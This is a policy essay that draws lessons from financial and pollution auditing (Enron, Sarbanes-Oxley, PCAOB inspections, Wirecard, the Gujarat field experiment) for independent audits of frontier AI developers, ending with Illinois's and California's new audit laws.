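Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the firms in question, and sent the paper to the SEC while the agency was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. His position doesn't invalidate the result, but the study measured client size, not consulting fees. Offices could also be strict on average and still give way to a client like Enron. The study is reasonable evidence that fees don't routinely buy leniency from firms that face very large lawsuits, but AI evaluators don't currently face lawsuits on that scale.

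### Bias that auditors don't notice

DeAngelo's argument assumes that lenient auditors know they are being lenient. In *The impossibility of auditor independence* (1997), Bazerman and two colleagues argued that the bias is mostly unconscious. Auditors know the managers who would suffer from an unfavorable report, but not the investors who would suffer from a false one. An honest auditor may therefore come to believe the answer that suits the client.

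Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore applied this argument to the Enron-era reforms in 2002. Penalties for fraud deter people who know they are lying, but not an auditor who sincerely believes a flattering figure. According to Martin, an accountant who summarised their article, they also doubted that stricter accounting standards would help, because even a little ambiguity produces bias. They wanted instead to remove the incentives that cause it.

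Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 professional auditors whom one of the four largest firms had recently hired from Andersen. Nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined that they were working for an outside investor.

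Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the second group (p = 0.037). The difference appeared even though there was no real client and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But it was small, and the experiment doesn't show which group was right, since the second group, working for an investor, may have been too strict.

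Moore and colleagues also ran two experiments with people who were not auditors. In one, participants advised either the buyer or the seller of a company and then privately estimated its value. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to one chosen by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Paying advisers a fixed fee, so that they gained nothing from a biased estimate, made no significant difference. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

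If evaluators are like these advisers, METR's refusal of company money will not remove the bias that can come from working closely with a developer's staff. The effect on METR is probably weaker, because the advisers had first been told to take a side. Penalties may also help more than Bazerman and his colleagues thought. A firm that fears lawsuits over careless work has a reason to make a second partner review each audit, and that partner may notice a bias that the first cannot see.

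### What Congress changed in 2002

In July 2002 the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which dealt with both the auditors and the people who oversee them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. Listed companies must pay the board a fee in proportion to their market value, so they cannot punish it by withholding money. The board's fines fund scholarships for accounting students, so it doesn't profit from imposing them. The SEC approves the board's budget and can remove its members for misconduct or for failing to enforce the rules.

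**Appointment.** An audit committee of independent directors, not the company's managers, must now appoint the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work, though the company still pays. Enron's audit committee had asked Andersen few hard questions, so the reform's effect depends heavily on who sits on the committee and how willing its members are to question the auditor.

**Consulting.** Auditors may not sell their audit clients eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations and internal auditing. The client's audit committee must approve most other services, such as tax advice, in advance. Andersen's internal audit work for Enron would now be illegal. Reynolds and Francis's results give some reason to doubt that fees were the main problem, but the ban also stops auditors from checking their own work, which is a problem regardless of the fee.

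**Partner rotation.** The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step aside after five years. The lead partner's limit was previously seven years, according to the audit firm EY (2017). The firm can stay indefinitely, so rotation disrupts personal relationships, but the client still pays the firm. Moore and colleagues' last experiment provides only weak evidence that this would help. Advisers who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for other advisers, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

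Researchers have struggled to measure the act's overall effect. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed 120 papers and cited surveys in which informed people thought that financial reporting had improved. Costs had been substantial, especially for smaller companies, but had fallen over time. According to the D&O Diary's summary, *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), the review found that many of the harms critics predicted did not occur, but that an overall benefit was hard to demonstrate. One difficulty is that Congress changed many rules for nearly all listed companies at about the same time, leaving few unaffected companies for comparison.

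The Sarbanes-Oxley Act could be worthwhile even if it prevented only a little fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that this cost shareholders $254 billion in 2004. They put the annual cost of complying with the act at $19.9 billion. On those figures, the act would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%, though they did not show that it had.

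### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB conducts yearly inspections of audit firms with more than 100 listed clients and inspects other firms at least once every three years. Its most serious common finding is a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The audited company's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

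The latest results, for 2025, appeared in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| *The "Big Four" above, combined* | 26% | 20% | 8% |
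| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors choose most of the audits they examine because they look risky, so fault rates across all audits are probably lower. Faults are much more common in audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors found them in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

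The Big Four's improvement is hard to interpret. Their combined deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its latest result. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), a sceptical commentary, puts the odds that chance explains the group's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. If the recent trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%.

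The inspectors may also have become more lenient, according to the commentary. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Audit firms also see their inspection reports in draft and have 30 days to challenge the findings. The four reports for 2024 had the same date, but those for 2025 were dated up to nine weeks apart, which could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to drop findings. The commentary describes this explanation as speculation. The law keeps the process confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the audits improved and how much more lenient the inspections became.

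This uncertainty exposes a weakness in the PCAOB's design. The fee that funds it makes it financially independent of the companies and audit firms it affects, but the SEC still approves its budget. An inspector of AI auditors would need protection from a hostile government as well as from developers.

### Wirecard and the case for changing firms

Inspectors and partner rotation have not prevented later failures. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in the Philippines probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held Wirecard's money, and had relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. AI evaluators take a similar risk when they rely on a developer's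 own benchmark scores or on records the developer has selected.

One remedy is to make companies change audit firms, not just partners. EU law has required this of listed companies, banks and insurers since 2016, normally after ten years, although countries could allow longer. Germany abolished its extensions after the Wirecard scandal. The United States has never adopted the rule. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required a study of it, and in 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, concluded that the rule might not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditor independence, because of its costs and the loss of the departing firm's knowledge.

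Andersen's collapse created an accidental test of how much fraud normally comes to light, because all its clients had to find new auditors at once. Dyck and colleagues compared how often earlier frauds were found at former Andersen clients and at other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, the rate at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients is the largest share of frauds that could normally come to light. They estimated this ratio at about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

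A new auditor can therefore expose problems that an old one missed or tolerated. But journalists, investors and short sellers were also examining Andersen's former clients closely, so the new auditors were not the only reason problems came to light. The new auditors also had an unusually strong reason to be suspicious, so a routine change every ten years would probably reveal less.

Compulsory rotation would be harder in frontier AI because there are few competent evaluators, and a developer forced to switch might have to hire a worse one. Instead, a second evaluator could repeat part of the first one's work every few years.

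### What AI audits still lack

Financial audits depend on several institutions that frontier AI does not yet have.

| Condition | Financial auditing in the United States | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Separate standards for companies' accounts and for auditors' work | Early standards for how evaluators work and report, but none for how safe a developer must be |
| A licensed profession | States license accountants and can withdraw the licence | No licence |
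| Liability to those who rely on the report | Investors can sue an auditor in some circumstances | No established duty to the public or other readers |
| An inspector of auditors | The PCAOB | None, though Brundage and colleagues propose one |

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) republishes a column complaining that the state's new law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist.

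Standards matter most because the other institutions depend on them. A court cannot easily decide that an auditor was careless, or an inspector that an audit was deficient, without some agreement about what good work looks like. But AI auditors could adopt part of the accountants' approach now. The PCAOB's main test is whether an auditor had enough evidence for the opinion, not whether the opinion turned out to be right. An inspector could apply the same test to a review of a developer's safety case, even while experts disagree about how to measure the risk.

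A defender of early AI audits could reply that accountants built much of this only after audits had become common. New York first licensed public accountants in 1896, and Congress required audits of listed companies in the 1930s. Congress created the PCAOB about seventy years later, which, as EY notes, ended more than a century of self-regulation. If Congress had waited for all four conditions, investors would have gone without mandatory audits for most of the twentieth century. Auditors also needed practice to learn which standards worked.

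This is a good argument for starting AI audits before every institution is ready, but not for leaving the inspector of auditors until last. Andersen's auditors were licensed, bound by professional standards and exposed to lawsuits, yet they still approved Enron's accounts. Accountants could also learn from thousands of bankruptcies, whereas the first lesson for AI auditors might be a severe accident. An inspector could start small, since there are only a handful of AI auditors.

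## Changing who appoints and pays the examiner

An inspector can punish an auditor for giving in to a client, but the client can still pressure the next one. The "auditee-pays" model, in which the client pays its own auditor, gives the client four separate powers. The client chooses the auditor, so it can avoid a strict one. It negotiates the fee, so it can offer too little for thorough work. It pays the bill, so it can delay or withhold the money. It also decides whether to renew the contract, so it can respond to an unwelcome report by hiring someone else next year.

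The party that pays an examiner doesn't also have to appoint them. A learner driver pays for her test, but she doesn't choose the examiner, negotiate the fee or decide whether he keeps his job, so her payment gives him little reason to pass her.

Many rules on auditor independence address only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues note that banning fees that depend on an audit's result is not enough, because the developer can still choose and drop its auditor.

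### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who appoints and pays the examiner comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured pollutants three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so auditors had presumably skipped some of the measurements they reported.

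The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
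- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

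Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty between the two groups.

| Late in the second year | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
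| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, so that they would pass without looking suspiciously good. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

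About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less than plants under the old system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

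The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to clean up.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual reforms, because every plant in the reformed system received all of them. Testing each one separately would have needed many more plants.

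Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts to depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers, or pass some of the money back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with repeat readings. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

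There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and inspection. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed then. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where the plant chose and paid them. This tentatively suggests that inspection can help even if the client keeps all four powers.

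Gujarat adopted a version of the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they no longer choose the auditor. Nobody appears to have measured whether this version works as well as the original, which paid auditors from a separate pool of money.

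### What may not carry over to AI

Frontier AI has far fewer companies and examiners than Gujarat, so a lottery would have few organisations to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test the safety of frontier AI employed only a few hundred people in total.

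AI evaluators' judgements are also harder to check than pollution readings. A college technician can repeat a sulphur dioxide reading at the same chimney with the same kind of equipment. A second evaluator could rerun METR's tests on the same version of a model, but would have no instrument for checking METR's judgement about catastrophic risk. Paying for accuracy would therefore be unwise for such judgements. If the payer measured accuracy by agreement with a second evaluator, both evaluators would have a reason to give the answer they expected from the other.

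An AI evaluator must also learn how a developer trains, uses and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggested that where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, assignments should last longer than a year. They thought that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reputational reasons to do good work, which might make reform less urgent in AI. But they added that even very concentrated markets could fail without regulatory oversight, as recent American history had shown.

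The experiment is relevant despite these differences, because it shows that the same firms can become much more honest when their incentives change. It gives much less guidance on how to change incentives in a market with five developers and a handful of evaluators.

### Six alternatives for AI

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to having the auditee pay: payment by insurers, pools run by regulators, payments from business customers in high-stakes sectors, industry-wide levies, and mixtures of these. They thought insurers and regulators deserved particular attention because both would care more about an accurate assessment than a satisfied client. But they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work and recommended none of them, calling instead for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026.

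The alternatives differ in who would hold each power:

| Arrangement | Chooses the examiner | Sets the fee | Pays | Decides on renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | Developer | Developer and examiner | Developer | Developer |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors and evaluator | Donors | Donors for money, developer for access |
| Pooled levy | Fund | Fund | Developers jointly | Fund |
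| Appointment by a regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Developer, the state or both | Regulator |
| Insurance | Insurer | Insurer and examiner | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer, unless the developer changes insurer |
| Investors or customers | Investors or customers | They and the examiner | Investors or customers | Investors or customers |
| Government testing | Government | Government | Taxpayers | Government, if it has a right of access |

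Philanthropy already supports much of the private evaluators' work, including METR's. This funding keeps developers from controlling an evaluator's money, but they can still turn the evaluator away. Donors also gain influence, and they may lose interest or care more about some risks than others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes grants as good for experimental methods but weaker on quality control and public accountability. Grants are probably best for developing new tests and worst for guaranteeing that every developer is audited regularly.

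A levy would provide steadier funding. In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each top company.

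The plan is vulnerable because companies would join voluntarily, and their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding. No single developer could dismiss an assessor, but several together could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the inspectors of American financial auditors, would prevent this. Someone would still have to choose the fund's board, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby over the appointments.

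A regulator could instead appoint the examiner. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They suggested that an authority appoint auditors from a pool according to their expertise, and that public money and industry fees together pay for oversight. These appointments would be open to political pressure. A government could choose lenient auditors to help its country's developers beat foreign rivals, or hostile ones for a company it dislikes. A lottery among qualified firms would limit both abuses, but officials would still decide which firms qualified.

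Insurers have a more direct reason to assess risk accurately, since they lose money if they underestimate it. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, therefore proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of verifiers that developers choose and pay. An insurer could employ examiners, charge risky developers more and refuse to cover the worst.

But insurers also want to sell policies. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this makes them safer regulators, because the most direct way to offer cheaper cover is to reduce risk. In a market with a few very large customers, an insurer might also win business by asking fewer questions, and a developer could shop around for an insurer as it now does for an auditor. The insurer would at least pay for some of its mistakes, which a lenient rating agency usually doesn't.

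An insurer that pays for the examination would have little reason to fund a search for safeguards that reduce the damage from a catastrophe but leave it above the policy's limit. Suppose a policy covers losses up to $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $50 billion. The insurer gains if the catastrophe becomes less likely, but a safeguard that cut the damage to $2 billion would save it nothing, because it would still owe the full $1 billion.

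Insurers may also be unable or unwilling to do the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they often cannot tell whether a customer has the controls it claims to have. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such controls. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Requiring developers to buy insurance could not by itself make insurers offer it.

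Developers could also insure one another. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that if the law made them share liability for each other's catastrophic failures, they might set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and monitor one another. They understand the technology better than ordinary insurers do. But rivals would be reluctant to open their records to each other, and they might all prefer to keep a bad finding from the public.

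Business customers and investors could demand an audit before they sign a contract or invest. In the interview *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed procurement and investor pressure as ways to make audits more common. These pressures don't necessarily change who holds the four powers, because the customer may tell the developer to hire an auditor. If customers pay for an audit themselves, each has a reason to wait for another to buy it. The same problem helped end investor-paid credit ratings.

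Their interests are also narrower than the public's. A bank that buys an AI agent cares much more about whether it leaks account details than about whether a stranger could use the same model to design a pathogen. Investors would want to know about a serious danger, but they might want it kept secret until they had sold their shares.

Governments can test models themselves instead of hiring a private examiner. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave more routine work to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a public body covering a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff. Their study describes who does such work in other industries but doesn't assess how well they do it, so it is stronger evidence that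 public testing is feasible than that it is better than private testing.

Thurnherr and colleagues write that government-designed tests offer good security, access to classified information and independence from companies, but are expensive and do little to help outside evaluators develop. Government testers are also open to political pressure, and they too depend on developers if access is voluntary. The UK's AISI doesn't need developers' money, but developers have sometimes given it only days to test a model.

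### A lottery with four developers

An example with invented numbers shows how a pooled levy and a lottery might work. Four developers, A, B, C and D, each pay $2 million a year into a fund. Four qualified evaluators, North, South, East and West, can each carry out one audit a year for a fixed fee of $2 million. The fund matches each developer with an evaluator by lottery.

If nobody has a conflict of interest, the developers and evaluators can be paired in 24 ways. A has a 25% chance of drawing any particular evaluator, and North earns $2 million whether or not its last report pleased A.

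Now suppose that East's lead auditors own shares in A and B, and that West sells monitoring software to both. The fund bars East and West from examining either developer, so A and B must take North and South, which leaves only East and West for C and D. The conflicts therefore narrow the draw for C and D as well, even though North and South have no conflict with either.

| Who cannot examine whom | Possible pairings | A's examiner |
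|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | 24 | Any of the four |
| East and West cannot examine A or B | 4 | North or South |
| South cannot examine A either | 2 | Always North |
| North cannot examine A either | 0 | Nobody |

South could be excluded from examining A for a reason as ordinary as hiring a researcher from A. After that, A always gets North and B always gets South, so the lottery no longer affects who examines them. North knows it will examine A again next year, and the two have time to grow comfortable with each other.

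A could also create a conflict on purpose. If it fears an audit by North, it can offer North a lucrative consulting contract. Once North accepts, the fund must either relax its rules or leave A without an audit. A could therefore veto an examiner even though it had formally lost the power to choose one. To prevent this, the fund would need to forbid evaluators in the pool from taking other business from any of the developers.

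Narrower exclusions would also help. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they examine and that other team members disclose theirs. They also suggest that recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a limited technical task. If East put auditors without shares in charge, it could examine A and B again, which would raise the number of possible pairings from 4 to 12.

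The fixed $2 million fee causes a different problem. If D runs many more internal systems than the others and a proper audit of it costs $3 million, the evaluator that draws D must lose $1 million or do a less thorough audit. The fund should therefore set a higher fee for D before the draw, because letting D and its evaluator negotiate one afterward would give D back some power over its examiner.

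### When the developer can still pay

Defenders of having developers pay their own auditors can reply that changing who appoints and pays the auditor is unnecessary if standards are clear and someone inspects the auditors. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, and a public inspector can penalise an auditor that signs off on accounts without enough evidence. The developer also benefits from selling its models, so it seems fair that it should pay for checking them.

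The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, takes roughly this approach. The largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence to assess them. A separate yearly audit would check whether a developer follows its safety framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. The regulator would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. An IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, Congress's auditor would report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

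Under this bill, a developer would still choose among the licensed IVOs and could reward a lenient one with more work. To deter leniency, the state's threat to close an IVO would have to outweigh that reward. AI Frontiers calls it a "key design flaw" to let developers select and pay their verifiers.

The evidence from Gujarat gives some support to both sides. Auditors there became more accurate after someone repeated their readings, even when the plant still paid them, which favours the defenders. But the old system already had certificates, compulsory rotation and a threat of decertification, and nearly three in ten readings still falsely showed compliance. The threat of penalties did little when nobody repeated the measurements. An inspector of AI auditors would therefore have to redo some of their work, not just read their reports, but there is no agreed standard for checking judgements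 about catastrophic risk.

It seems tolerable for the developer to pay for an audit of a factual question, such as whether it ran the monitoring it promised, because a second auditor can check the same logs and a regulator can punish a false answer. Checking the auditor's work is a weaker safeguard when the audit judges overall risk, so in that case it matters more to take away the developer's power to choose the auditor and renew its contract.

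Changing who appoints the auditor need not require a new source of money. A developer could pay a published fee for an auditor that someone else draws from a list, much as plants in Gujarat now do. Because there are so few evaluators, a single term of perhaps three years, with no immediate reappointment, would probably work better than a new draw every year. The auditor would have time to learn how the developer works, and would have no renewal at stake when it wrote its last report.

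## What the law now requires of AI audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under its law, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor and can rehire it. California has regulated the auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. In the EU, developers that sign a code of practice promise to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions.

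### The audit clause in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress had called an audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors or settled standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

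The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, the company must hire a third party every year to audit it. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see any reports until well into 2028 or later.

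Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm with no such experts on its permanent staff could therefore qualify if it had worked with some as contractors. No state body approves auditors in advance. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing that has no settled meaning for frontier AI.

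The developer may pay the auditor but may not make any payment depend on the result. It also may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether a contract to supply the developer with monitoring software would. The clause doesn't require the developer to change auditors after some years, so an auditor can keep the same client indefinitely.

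The rules for individual auditors are looser still. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, but the act doesn't specify which conflicts disqualify someone. An auditor who was discussing a job with the developer could apparently stay on the audit as long as the report disclosed it.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The text is narrower. It covers only section 10, which leaves out the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Under section 10, a large frontier developer must:

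- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework;
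- redact published documents only for permitted reasons, and explain the redactions.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

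The auditor therefore checks the developer largely against rules that the developer wrote. If a framework promises continuous monitoring of the company's internal AI agents, and the logs show that monitoring was off for six weeks, the auditor should report a material deviation. If the framework never promised monitoring, the same gap would not violate it, even if the gap was dangerous.

This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, so each precise promise adds a way to be fined. The NYU Stern Center quotes a framework in which the company says it "may also solicit external expert input", wording that no auditor could find the company had violated. The act limits vagueness a little by listing ten subjects that every framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic.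 But a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair reason for legislators to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but a weaker one for letting a developer leave its own thresholds imprecise.

The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor more scope than the framework does. If a developer announces that its safeguards keep a risk low, an auditor checking compliance with section 10 has to consider whether the announcement was misleading, which means looking at the evidence for it. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an auditor short of time or expertise could easily accept that defence, but a determined auditor has grounds to examine the risk itself.

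The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. This is an improvement on voluntary evaluations, but the act does not explicitly grant a right to run tests on a model or interview staff. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict taking notes and copying or keeping documents. After the Hugging Face attack, METR worked under similar limits at OpenAI and could use the full transcripts only during its visits.

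At the end of the audit, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10. It must describe material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend any improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report sets out the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

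### Whether Illinois can read the full report

The act gives Illinois no right to see the unredacted audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it.

Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public records requests. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected that the offices might sometimes hold one, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or the attorney general obtained it in a lawsuit. But the clause doesn't require anyone to give them one.

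The developer may redact only trade secrets and material whose release would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. But only the developer and its auditor can compare the redacted report with the full one, and the developer makes the redactions after the auditor has finished. The next year's auditor could check them, since the redaction rules are part of section 10, but by then the state would have relied on the redacted report for about a year.

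Only the attorney general can sue under the act. A developer that fails to have an audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest it would hardly matter. An adverse audit could still hurt a developer more than the penalty if customers or investors read it. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor and gives no state body the power to disqualify one.

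### California's auditors and verifiers

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for specialist verifiers, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register for a broader group of auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must describe their qualifications and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. IVOs may charge those companies market rates, but not fees that depend on the result.

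The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status. Grounds to consider include misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance or funding, but the reports need not include audit results.

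According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer whose certified model hurt someone had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have made a lenient certificate very valuable, much as regulation once made credit ratings valuable whether or not they were accurate. Under the enacted law, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is only relevant evidence and doesn't decide the case. Developers may still want a favourable audit for a future trial, but they gain much less from it.

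The legislature also dropped a proposed standards commission. Its seven members would have included the attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board, or their delegates (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency will instead consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology, but their employers have an interest in criteria that are easy to meet.

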